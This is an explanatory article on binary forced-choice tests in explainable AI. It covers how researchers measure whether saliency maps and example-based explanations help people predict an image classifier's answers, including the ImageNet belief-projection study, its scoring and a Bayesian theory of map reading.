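# Measuring Whether Explanations Help People Predict an AI's Classifications: Binary Choice Tests and Their Scores

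## Testing understanding by asking people to predict a model's answer

A binary prediction test measures whether an explanation of an AI model helps people predict the model's answers. The participant sees an input, such as a photograph, and two possible answers, then chooses the one they think the model will give. To score well, participants must predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Researchers run these tests mainly in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops and tests ways of making a model's decisions understandable to people.

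In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict a model's classifications. As a cover story, they told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and that their job was to guess how it would classify each one. One trial showed a photograph of a barn with two labels, "Barn" and "Flagpole". Almost anyone would recognize the barn, but the model classified the photograph as "Flagpole", so choosing "Barn" counted as a failed prediction.

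The "robot" was a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It was a version of ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition network. An item's ground truth is its correct label, regardless of the model's output or the participant's answer. Here, the ground truth is "barn".

Some participants saw only the photograph and the labels. Others also got an explanation, which in practice means any material researchers offer to make the model's answer understandable. A formal definition "remains elusive", as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) admit in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The fullest version of the barn trial included two kinds of explanation. Explanation by examples shows a few items from the model's training data, in this case two barns and two flagpoles. A saliency map is an overlay marking the parts of an input that mattered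 most to the model's answer, either with a colour scale from red (most important) to blue (least important) or by blurring the parts that mattered little. The map for the barn photograph marked the weathervane as more important than the building. A participant who notices this has reason to suspect that the classifier got the photograph wrong, and to switch to "Flagpole".

That switch depends on a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, equate the user's mental model with their understanding of the AI system. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to measure some behaviour that depends on it.

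### Why prediction counts as evidence

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the evaluation in interpretability research came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives into three kinds, by how closely each resembles real use. In the first, experts do the real task with the explanation in hand, which is the most convincing test and the most expensive. In the second, lay people do a simplified task. In the third, researchers compute a score from the explanation alone, without involving other people. Prediction tests are of the second kind. They don't require experts such as doctors or judges, and they test the explanation without tying it to one application.

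The proposal included two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, as in the barn trial, the participant gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the participant is also told the model's output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made this task easier to score. Their participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. In the barn example, an experimenter could reveal that the model answered "Flagpole", paint out the weathervane, and ask the participant what the model would answer now. Today, "counterfactual simulation" usually refers to this later version.

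Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a task called "binary forced choice", in which participants see two explanations and choose the better one. Despite its similar name, this task does not involve predicting a model's answer.

A model is called simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal value this property because it indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, built its explainable AI programme around much the same definition. According to *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), people build mental models from explanations, and good mental models yield good predictions, so the quality of the predictions measures the quality of the explanation.

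People build mental models from more than the explanation, including what they already believe about computers and barns. Yang and colleagues therefore measure an explanation by how much it improves prediction over a control group that never saw one. A good prediction also may not come from a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. They call the prediction task a "quick window" into mental models, but they want researchers to pair it with a confidence rating and a written justification, and to use at least one other method.

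Participants can also predict well with little effort by assuming that the model will answer as they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. This works well if both the model and the participant are usually right, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

These objections do not rule out a more modest defence of the test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding, and as a minimum requirement. If an explanation cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting, where they have nothing else to go on, it is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice, which would make a failed test more informative than a passed one.

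### Why not just ask people whether they understand?

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they can predict its answers. Researchers often do the former, using questionnaires on what Hoffman and colleagues call explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. But users can feel that they understand a system when they don't.

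In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 participants to choose the best ages for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the optimal ages after each. One group of 63 also received explanations with real information about what determines the optimal age. A second group received "placebic" explanations, which looked like explanations but contained nothing new. The third group received no explanation. All three groups then faced ten new scenarios without help.

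The group with informative explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025) and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Placebic explanations had no detectable benefit, yet participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. The informative group also made smaller errors than people given no explanation, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = .07). The task differs from the barn trial in that participants looked for the best answer, which here matched the calculator's answer. For questionnaires, though, the comparison between informative and placebic explanations is the relevant one.

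Studies that test prediction also found no clear link between people's own judgments and their accuracy. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations on a seven-point scale and checked whether high ratings went with correct counterfactual predictions. For movie reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of being correct. That interval includes zero, but they note that it doesn't rule out a modest link. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked users to work out the goal of a software agent that learns by reward from an explanation of its behavior. Users' reported confidence, ease and understanding did not track their accuracy.

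People overrate their understanding of how things work until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews researchers' arguments that simplified explanations of single decisions contribute to this illusion. Shymanski and colleagues mention an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

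Predicting a model's answer is not the final goal. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results on a prediction task did not carry over to a task in which people made actual decisions with the AI's help. A prediction score does measure something people can do, but not everything one might want them to do.

### Two meanings of "fidelity"

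Yang and colleagues use "fidelity" for the agreement between a participant's prediction of the model's answer and the actual answer. Baer and colleagues note that much of the field uses "fidelity" or "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer. They prefer to call this "correctness", and "explanation correctness" is the clearer name.

Fidelity in Yang and colleagues' sense describes a person's predictions, while explanation correctness describes the explanation, so one can be high when the other is low. Suppose the saliency map on the barn photograph accurately shows that the weathervane drove the model's answer. If participants look at the map and still choose "Barn", explanation correctness is high and fidelity is low. If the map is nonsense, but its strangeness alone makes people suspect an error, fidelity on this trial is high and explanation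 correctness is low. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "simulatability" for people's predictions and "faithfulness" for the match between an explanation and the model's decision process.

Fidelity also differs from first-order accuracy, the share of trials on which the participant's choice matches the ground truth. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classification, reports the two separately because a participant can name the bird correctly but miss the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without being able to name the bird.

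A participant can correctly predict a model's mistake by making the same mistake. Suppose the model has labelled a photograph of a silky terrier as a Yorkshire terrier. Someone who knows little about dogs may also take it for a Yorkshire terrier, expect the model to be right, and answer "Yorkshire terrier". The prediction is correct, even though the participant has not noticed that the model is wrong.

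### Forced choice, strict and loose

Yang and colleagues call their task two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and the method goes back to Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century. In a typical version, a very dim light appears at the top or bottom of a display, and the observer must say which, without the option of answering "I don't know."

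The design keeps a person's caution from being mistaken for inability. In a simpler experiment, a light either appears or does not, and the observer answers yes or no. A cautious observer might honestly say "no" on every trial and seem unable to see the light. If the same person has to choose whether the light appeared at the top or the bottom, they may be right far more often than chance. Caution no longer interferes because each trial contains one location with the light and one without it, and the observer only has to compare them.

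In strict 2AFC, participants see two stimuli and choose the one that contains the signal, but in the barn trial they see one stimulus and choose between two labels. Four example pictures may also be on the screen, but the participant classifies only the barn. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, call the single-stimulus task "A–Not A" (others say "yes–no" or "one-interval"). They consider it incorrect to call it 2AFC, even though the participant must pick one of two responses. Most explanation studies that describe their task as 2AFC nevertheless use the single-stimulus form.

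The distinction matters because the two designs invite different response biases. With one stimulus at a time, a participant can favour one answer throughout the session, particularly when the trials are hard. Düvel and Kopiez call this criterion bias. It cannot arise in strict 2AFC, because assigning one stimulus to A also assigns the other to B. Participants can still show position bias, such as a preference for the stimulus on the left. Strict forced choice also leaves room for other biases. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes observers whose answers depended on earlier trials, for example because they tended to avoid the option that had just been correct.

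In a test about a classifier, the main bias is a general tendency to trust or distrust the model. In the barn design, a participant can choose the true label on every trial. A stricter test would show two photographs, say that the model misclassified exactly one, and ask which. Trusting the model in general would not help participants answer. Researchers still have a decent reason to prefer the looser test, because it is closer to real use. Someone checking a classifier's output normally sees a single case, not a pair known to contain one error. Düvel and Kopiez make this argument for listening tests, since people ordinarily hear one recording at a time. However, scores on the looser test mix what participants know about the model with how much they trust it.

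### The four outcomes and three scores

Each trial has four possible outcomes, since the model is either right or wrong and the participant either predicts its answer or does not. The table gives invented counts for one participant over 100 trials. As in the barn experiment, one of the two options is always the true label.

| | Participant predicts the model's answer | Participant predicts the other answer | Total |
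|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 48 (chooses the true label) | 12 (chooses the false label) | 60 |
| Model wrong | 14 (chooses the false label) | 26 (chooses the true label) | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Someone who answers "Barn" in the barn trial adds one to the 26. Three scores follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of trials with a correct model answer on which the participant predicts that answer: 48 / 60 = 0.80.
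- Specificity is the share of trials with a wrong model answer on which the participant predicts that answer: 14 / 40 = 0.35.
- Accuracy is the share of all trials on which the participant predicts the model's answer, in other words overall fidelity: (48 + 14) / 100 = 0.62.

First-order accuracy uses the cells in which the participant chose the true label: (48 + 26) / 100 = 0.74. This participant is better at recognising what is in the pictures than at predicting the model's answers.

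Accuracy depends on the trial mix, the proportion of trials on which the model is right, written p. Here p is 0.60, and

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.62.

The experimenter sets p by choosing the trials. A participant who tosses a coin will get about 0.5 on all three scores, whatever p is. A participant who always chooses the true label will get a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of p, so their accuracy will be 0.9 if the model is wrong on 10% of trials and 0.3 if it is wrong on 70%.

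Specificity also needs careful interpretation. The invented participant chose the false label on 35% of the trials where the model was wrong and on only 20% of those where it was right (12 of 60). This suggests that the participant had some sense of when the model errs but leaned strongly towards trusting it, even though their specificity of 0.35 is below the coin's 0.5. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, scores that sense (discrimination) separately from the lean (criterion).

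## The ImageNet experiment: can people guess a classifier's mistakes?

The barn trial comes from an online experiment. Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $2.50 each for about fifteen minutes' work. They excluded 25 who spent less than a second per trial. The remaining 631 each predicted the classifier's answer on 150 trials without feedback, so they could not learn by trial and error how the classifier tended to answer.

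### How the trials were built

The photographs came from a 1,000-category version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Yang and colleagues' way of choosing examples required a classifier that could learn a category from a handful of pictures and then give the probability that a new picture belongs to it. They therefore replaced the last layer of ResNet-50 with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that can do both. Across all 1,000 categories, the modified classifier's first choice was correct for 52.86% of images.

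They then narrowed the material to 100 categories: 25 that the classifier handled well, 25 that it handled badly, and 50 that it tended to confuse with those. They drew 150 photographs from these categories, 50 that the classifier labelled correctly and 100 that it got wrong, so the trial mix p is one third.

In each trial, participants chose between the classifier's answer and one other label. When the classifier was wrong, the other label was the true one. When it was right, the other label was picked at random from the two categories most confusable with the true label for that classifier.

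Nobody told participants that the classifier would be wrong two times out of three. The cover story's wording was "sometimes makes mistakes", which most people would take to mean a minority of cases. Yang and colleagues reproduce the trial screen from the fullest version of the task. It includes the warning again, along with an instruction to look closely at the examples.

The experiment had 15 conditions, which varied in three ways. The two options had either real names or the generic names "Category A" and "Category B". Examples were absent, helpful or random. Saliency maps were absent, coloured or blurred. Yang and colleagues dropped the three of the 18 possible combinations that had generic names and no examples, because participants would have had no basis for choosing. Coloured and blurred maps had almost the same effects, and the main analysis pools them.

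### Bayesian teaching

Yang and colleagues chose examples by a method called Bayesian teaching, rather than simply picking typical barns and flagpoles. The method models explanation as teaching. The teacher knows what the learner should conclude and chooses examples by predicting what the learner would infer from them. In the experiment, the desired conclusion was the classifier's answer, and a simulated learner stood in for the human participant. The same group later applied the method to radiology.

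For the barn photograph, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Take the photograph, the classifier's answer ("Flagpole") and the other option ("Barn").
2. Draw 1,000 random pairs of flagpole pictures and 1,000 random pairs of barn pictures from the training data. Combining them gives a million candidate sets of four examples.
3. For each set, compute the probability that the simulated learner, after seeing only those four pictures, would call the photograph a flagpole.
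4. Show participants a set for which this probability is high.

Write d for the photograph, y* for the classifier's answer, A for the two examples from that category and B for the two from the other. The learner's probability of reaching the classifier's answer is

L(y* | A, B, d) = f(d | A) / [f(d | A) + f(d | B)]

Here f(d | A) measures how well the photograph fits a category known only from the two pictures in A. The network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and f is a bell curve over those numbers, centred near the average of the two examples. A photograph whose numbers are close to theirs gets a high value. If f(d | A) were 0.09 and f(d | B) were 0.01, the learner would answer "Flagpole" with probability 0.9.

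The teacher's probability of choosing a particular set follows from Bayes' rule, with every candidate set equally likely at the start:

P(A, B | y*, d) = L(y* | A, B, d) / (the sum of L over all candidate sets)

The teacher is more likely to show a set of examples the more reliably it leads the learner to the classifier's answer. In practice, Yang and colleagues used a cut-off, calling a set "helpful" if the learner's probability of reaching the classifier's answer was above 0.8. The probabilities for the "random" sets were spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the 150 trials, so these sets were not quite random, and many of them led the learner away from the classifier's answer.

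The lesson is meant to teach the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the barn trial, helpful examples are therefore ones that make a picture of a barn seem to belong with the flagpoles. But they have this effect on a learner that shares the classifier's network. Yang and colleagues defend this choice because ResNet-50 learned from human labels and reproduces them well. That is reasonable when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, the network and most people classify the photograph differently. The learner is therefore a poor stand-in for a person on the trials where a person most needs help.

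The saliency maps apply the same idea to pixels. Instead of asking which pictures would lead a learner to the classifier's answer, one asks which parts of this picture would. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random masks, each of which lets some smooth patches of the photograph through and hides the rest. They ran every masked photograph through ResNet-50 and noted g, the probability it gave to the label in question. The map is the average of the masks m, weighted by those probabilities:

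map = Σ mᵢ g(y | d, mᵢ) / Σ g(y | d, mᵢ)

A region counts as important if masks that reveal it tend to produce the label. In a picture of seven goldfish, for example, averaging matters because a mask that reveals any one of them will score well, and only the average highlights all seven. The procedure differs from an existing technique called RISE only in how it generates masks.

Participants had to predict the modified classifier, but the maps come from the original ResNet-50, a closely related network. The maps therefore mark what would have supported the modified classifier's answer in the original network, which slightly weakens any claim that the explanations are correct.

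### Without help, people expect the right answer

To interpret the scores, Yang and colleagues describe three idealised participants: one who picks at random, one with a perfect mental model of the classifier, and a pure belief-projector who always knows the true label. The table compares them with two groups of actual participants: 76 who saw only the photograph and two real category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

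| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief-projecting | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Control group | 49.83% (48.83–50.84) | 85.26% (83.12–87.22) | 32.54% (30.96–34.13) |
| Full explanation | 55.04% (52.58–57.48) | 78.90% (71.59–84.80) | 43.98% (39.68–48.37) |

The control group predicted most of the classifier's correct answers but missed about two thirds of its mistakes. This pattern shows that participants were not guessing at random, even though their overall accuracy was about what random guessing would produce. Their results were much closer to those of the belief-projecting participant than to those of the random one.

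The full explanation raised specificity by about 11 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by about 6. Accuracy rose overall because error trials were twice as common as trials the classifier got right. Yang and colleagues tested the differences with logistic regression, in which a coefficient β gives the change in the log-odds of a correct prediction. β was 0.49 (standard error 0.05) for specificity, which means the explanation multiplied the odds of correctly predicting a mistake by about 1.6. It was −0.43 (0.12) for sensitivity and 0.21 (0.03) for accuracy. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

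The gains are not large in practical terms. Even with real names, curated examples and a map under every picture, participants still missed more than half of the classifier's mistakes. Their results also varied more than the control group's, so the explanations seem to have helped some people and hardly helped others.

### What the maps did and what the examples did

The comparison above combines two kinds of explanation. To separate their effects, Yang and colleagues used data from all 631 participants and controlled for how familiar the categories were and how well the classifier performed on the category it had predicted.

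Saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's answer when it was wrong (β = 0.43, standard error 0.03) and made their predictions worse when it was right (β = −0.56, standard error 0.07). Participants who saw maps chose the true label less often in both kinds of trial, which accounts for both results. Yang and colleagues conclude that the maps encouraged people to consider that the classifier might be mistaken. They suggest that a map can show that the classifier is attending to something irrelevant or ambiguous, such as thin metal strips, which occur in pictures of both electric fans and buckles.

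Simply showing people examples made no detectable difference to how well they predicted the classifier's answers, either when it was right (β = −0.13, p = .11) or when it was wrong (β = 0.02, p = .49). Helpful examples improved prediction compared with random ones when the classifier was right (β = 0.77, 0.08), but had no clear effect when it was wrong (β = 0.06, p = .08).

The simulated learner's probabilities likewise predicted how well participants did on trials where the classifier was right (β = 0.77, 0.05), but not on trials where it was wrong (β = −0.01, p = .89). Yang and colleagues count this as a success for Bayesian teaching, because the method anticipated which examples would help and which would mislead. It is only a partial success, because the examples for error trials led the simulated learner to the classifier's wrong answer but did not lead real people there.

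Part of the benefit of helpful examples may be the absence of harm, because they were compared with sets of examples that were often misleading. The two kinds of condition also used different sets of 150 trials. Together, these trials contain 167 distinct pairs of categories, more than one set of 150 could hold, so the sets differed in more than their examples. The statistical controls for familiarity and category accuracy should account for some of this difference.

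In a smaller study in the paper's supplement, participants saw a photograph, its category and two pairs of examples, and picked the pair they thought had influenced the classifier more. The 74 people in the analysis chose helpful pairs over random ones only 53.05% of the time, and over deliberately misleading ones 64.14% of the time. The preference for helpful pairs was stronger for unfamiliar categories.

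*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, casts some doubt on whether maps and examples play separate roles. Each of its 160 participants received one of four treatments: no explanation, maps, helpful examples, or both. A third of the 89 trials used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but classifiers get confidently wrong. According to the fitted coefficients, a typical participant predicted about 26% of those errors without explanations, 49% with maps, 35% with examples, and 47% with both. Maps helped less on more ordinary errors, raising the figure from about 28% to 44%. Folke and colleagues think this is because the classifier tends to attend to stranger features in adversarial images, and maps make this visible.

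When the classifier was right, every kind of explanation made people's predictions less accurate. Maps lowered accuracy only slightly, from roughly 97% to 95%, while helpful examples lowered it to 88%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples help people confirm correct answers. In the first experiment, people predicted correct classifications better with helpful examples than with misleading ones, but here they did worse with helpful examples than with no examples.

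### The evidence from familiarity

A gap between sensitivity and specificity is weak evidence for belief projection, because anyone who thinks classifiers are reliable would produce one. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific sign. If people predict the classifier by consulting their own answer, they should expect it to succeed on the pictures they find easy. Knowing more about the categories should then make their predictions more accurate when the classifier is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

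Seven raters went through the trials and marked a trial as familiar if they thought they could match its pictures to the two category names. A pair's familiarity score is the share of raters who did so. It is easy to match pictures to "barn" and "flagpole", but hard to match them to "Yorkshire terrier" and "silky terrier" without knowing dogs.

As predicted, familiarity was associated with better prediction on trials where the classifier was right (β = 1.10, standard error 0.04) and worse prediction where it was wrong (β = −0.92, standard error 0.02). The familiarity score runs from 0, when no rater found a pair familiar, to 1, when all seven did. Across that range, the odds of predicting the classifier correctly roughly tripled when it was right and fell by about 60% when it was wrong.

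Saliency maps reduced both the advantage of familiarity when the classifier was right (β = −0.51, 0.08) and its disadvantage when the classifier was wrong (β = 0.70, 0.05). Examples did the same (β = −1.01 and 0.33), though they seemed most useful for unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right. The suggested reason is that four pictures can teach someone roughly what a silky terrier looks like, but people must already know that to judge whether a map highlights sensible features.

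Yang and colleagues consider the weakening of the familiarity effect their most compelling evidence. Knowing more about the material helps in most tests, but here it makes people worse on error trials, which suggests that they use their own answer as a guide to the classifier's. The maps improve error prediction most on the pictures people find easy. A participant who knows that a picture shows a barn and still answers "Flagpole" must be separating what the picture shows from how the classifier will label it. On this reading, the explanations not only supply facts about a network but also lead people to treat the classifier as having its own beliefs. Psychology experiments have similarly found that people predict others by starting from their own preferences and judgements and adjusting from there.

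The main gap in the argument is that the experiment never asked participants what they thought the pictures showed. Yang and colleagues use the true label as a proxy, since people are generally good at ImageNet categories. But with this proxy, we cannot distinguish participants who assume the classifier answers as they would from those who assume it answers as people in general would, or that it is usually right. On an easy photograph, all three assumptions lead to "Barn". The familiarity effect may also have weakened simply because the maps made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, and the published coefficients are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

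### A theory of how people read a saliency map

If some maps help and others mislead, it would be useful to know which is which before running an experiment. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a formula for this. They define understanding as agreement between what the AI does and a person's mental model of what it does. An explanation is then a piece of evidence, and the person updates the mental model by Bayes' rule:

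P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map, c is one possible answer, and the sum runs over both options. The result, P(c | e, x), is the probability that a person who has seen the map will predict answer c.

The prior, p(c | x), is what the person expects before seeing any explanation, and this term captures belief projection. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), contains the theory's new assumption, that people read a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each answer. A person would circle the building to justify "Barn" and the thin object on the roof to justify "Flagpole". A map that highlights the weathervane looks more like the second drawing, so it moves the person towards "Flagpole".

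To put numbers on the comparison, the theory borrows a law from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity runs from 0, when the map and the drawing share no highlighted area, to 1, when they have the same pattern. The only adjustable number is λ, which sets how steeply the likelihood falls as similarity decreases. Suppose a person gives "Barn" a prior of 0.8, the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the barn drawing and 0.7 to the flagpole drawing, and λ is 5. The likelihood is then higher for "Flagpole" than for "Barn" by a factor of exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, and the probability of predicting "Flagpole" rises from 0.2 to about 0.65.

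The test used the 89 photographs from the adversarial-image study. The classifier had labeled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. A control group of 41 people predicted its answers without maps, and their average response to each photograph became the prior. Another 46 people did the same task with maps. Two further groups supplied the drawings, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the false ones. Yang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and the results supported all six hypotheses.

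The control group chose the true label on 73% of trials. They predicted about 33% of the classifier's errors and 86% of its correct answers. With maps, people predicted about 47% and 83%. The formula gave 45% and 84%, although it treats error trials and correct trials the same way. Across photographs, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and people's responses was .86.

That correlation somewhat overstates the theory's success, because the prior is measured from other people's answers to the same photographs and would correlate with the map group's responses even if the maps had done nothing. A more informative test compares the full formula with a version that has the prior but no likelihood. The full formula's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The paper also reports that maps changed the prediction score on a photograph by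 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies an error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. The likelihood therefore removes roughly two fifths of the error that the prior leaves, which is a real contribution from a model with one free parameter. This contribution extends to bad maps, which made people's predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The formula also beat two other variants, one that compared maps and drawings pixel by pixel (p = .02) and one that broke Shepard's rule that generalisation always declines with dissimilarity (p = .003). No one holds either variant as a theory. The comparison did not include a more serious rival, the hypothesis that any map, whatever it highlights, makes people slightly more inclined to expect an error.

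Another concern is that the drawing instructions differed slightly between the two labels, although the theory requires both drawings to be the person's own justification for an answer. People drawing for the true label were told to enclose the object, while people drawing for the false label were told to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to". Yang and colleagues also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label because their drawings strayed too far from the group's average. This rule was looser than the one they had registered, but the stricter rule gave similar results.

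### Evidence on the theory since 2022

Nobody seems to have tested the formula directly on new photographs or on another kind of map, but later studies are relevant to its two components.

The clearest evidence on projection comes from economics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make nine choices with real money at stake and then predict what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose for a user facing the same problems. One problem was how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. On average, people gave 27 and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the chatbot's.

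Unlike the ImageNet experiment, this design records each person's own answer and uses a question about generosity, which has no correct answer. He and colleagues could therefore separate two kinds of projection. People assumed that the chatbot would choose much as humans do, and each person's prediction also leaned towards their own choice. For every extra token someone gave away, their prediction for the chatbot rose by about a third of a token. This also held for a giving problem participants had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. When 300 new people predicted other humans' choices instead, the lean was about as strong, which fits the theory's premise that people model an AI the way they model anyone else. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference. The task involved no explanations, so it doesn't show whether a map would reduce the effect.

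Other experiments suggest that the purest form of belief projection is too simple. In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), people who were given no explanations correctly predicted which natural photographs machines would misclassify and what the wrong answers would be. Some of these mistakes are easy to understand once you see them, such as a machine taking a straw beach umbrella for a broom. In the earlier experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people chose between a network's label for a computer-generated pattern and a label taken from another pattern, and they could anticipate the network's choice.

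The second result is compatible with projection, since people who ask themselves what the pattern looks like may well choose the network's label. The first is harder to reconcile with projection, because a participant who always expected the right answer could not have produced it. *When will AI misclassify?* proposes that people can sense how hard a picture is to classify. They may project their own difficulty onto the machine as well as their own answer, and in the 2022 formula this would appear as a prior closer to even on hard pictures. The formula can accommodate that shift because it takes the prior from data, but it does not explain why the shift occurs.

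Less evidence exists on whether people compare a map with the one they would draw themselves. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) had people judge highlighted words that supposedly explained a language model's answers. They rated highlights made by humans above those computed from the model, but only when the answer was correct. The paper suggests that people check an explanation against the one they expected to see, which is close to what the theory assumes. But the participants were rating quality, and people can dislike a map without changing their prediction.

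More recent models of how people use explanations assume different mental steps. *CoAX* (2026) combines strategies that researchers observed in users reading feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input mattered, with limits on human memory and attention. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) models people doing forward and counterfactual simulation with either a list of weights or a decision tree. Its simulated user picks the strategy with the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. In this model, what people take from an explanation depends partly on how much effort they are willing to make, and the 2022 formula has no term for effort.

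## How the choice of score changes the ImageNet verdict

The full explanation in the ImageNet experiment raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points, but the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the trials. Yang and colleagues published enough detail to work out how the result would have changed if the test had included fewer errors, and whether people became better at telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers or just expected more errors. The results below are new calculations from their published rates.

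### Accuracy at other trial mixes

Accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity by the trial mix p, the share of trials on which the model is right:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

The full explanation lowered sensitivity by 6.36 points and raised specificity by 11.44. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is therefore

−6.36p + 11.44(1 − p) = 11.44 − 17.80p

| Classifier right on | No explanation | Full explanation | Difference (points) | Always choosing the true label |
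|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of trials (as tested) | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 | 33.3% |
| 1/2 | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 74.7% | 71.9% | −2.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 | 90% |

The effects on the two groups cancel out at p = 11.44 / 17.80, or about 0.64. If the classifier is right more often than that, the same explanation makes people's predictions less accurate overall. The modified classifier's actual accuracy across all of ImageNet is 52.86%, which would give a gain of about two points.

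The first row differs slightly from the published accuracies of 49.83% and 55.04%. The published sensitivities and specificities probably come from a fitted regression rather than raw counts, because their confidence intervals are symmetrical in log-odds.

At p = 0.8, a participant who knows nothing about the classifier can score 80% by always choosing the true label. This strategy beats both groups whenever p is above about 0.69. At the experiment's own mix, always choosing the false label does best and would have scored 67%, well above the 55% of people with the full explanation. Anything that made participants more suspicious therefore tended to raise their accuracy in this experiment, whether or not it told them anything about the classifier.

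These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same at other mixes of right and wrong classifications. Participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to notice how often the classifier was wrong and adjust. But a classifier that is right 90% of the time probably makes different mistakes from one that is right half the time, and those mistakes could be easier or harder to predict.

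### When is a caught error worth the false alarms?

Accuracy counts every failed prediction equally, but in practice trusting a wrong answer is often worse than doubting a right one. Out of 1,000 classifications at p = 0.9, 100 are wrong. The explanation would help people anticipate about 11 more of these errors, but it would also lead them to doubt about 57 more of the 900 correct answers. Trusting a wrong answer would have to be about five times as bad as doubting a right one for the explanation to be worthwhile.

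More generally, let k be the cost of missing a model error divided by the cost of doubting a correct answer. The explanation pays if

k × (1 − p) × 11.44 > p × 6.36

or k > 0.556 × p / (1 − p). The threshold is 0.28 at the experiment's own mix, 2.2 at p = 0.8 and 55 at p = 0.99. For a tool that sorts holiday photographs, a missed error is hardly five times as bad as a moment's needless doubt. For one that reads medical scans it may be far worse than that, although needless doubt also costs more there. The experiment can't supply k, because k depends on what people use the classifier for.

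### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People with the full explanation expected errors more often, both when the classifier was wrong and when it was right. They could do this without being any better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. Signal detection theory separates a greater tendency to expect errors from a better ability to tell when they will occur.

The theory assumes that on each trial the participant forms an impression of how likely the classifier is to be right. These impressions are noisy, but on average they are stronger on trials where the classifier is right. The participant sets a cut-off and predicts the true label whenever the impression is above it. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average impressions on the two kinds of trial, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.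 A negative c means the participant leans towards expecting the classifier to be right.

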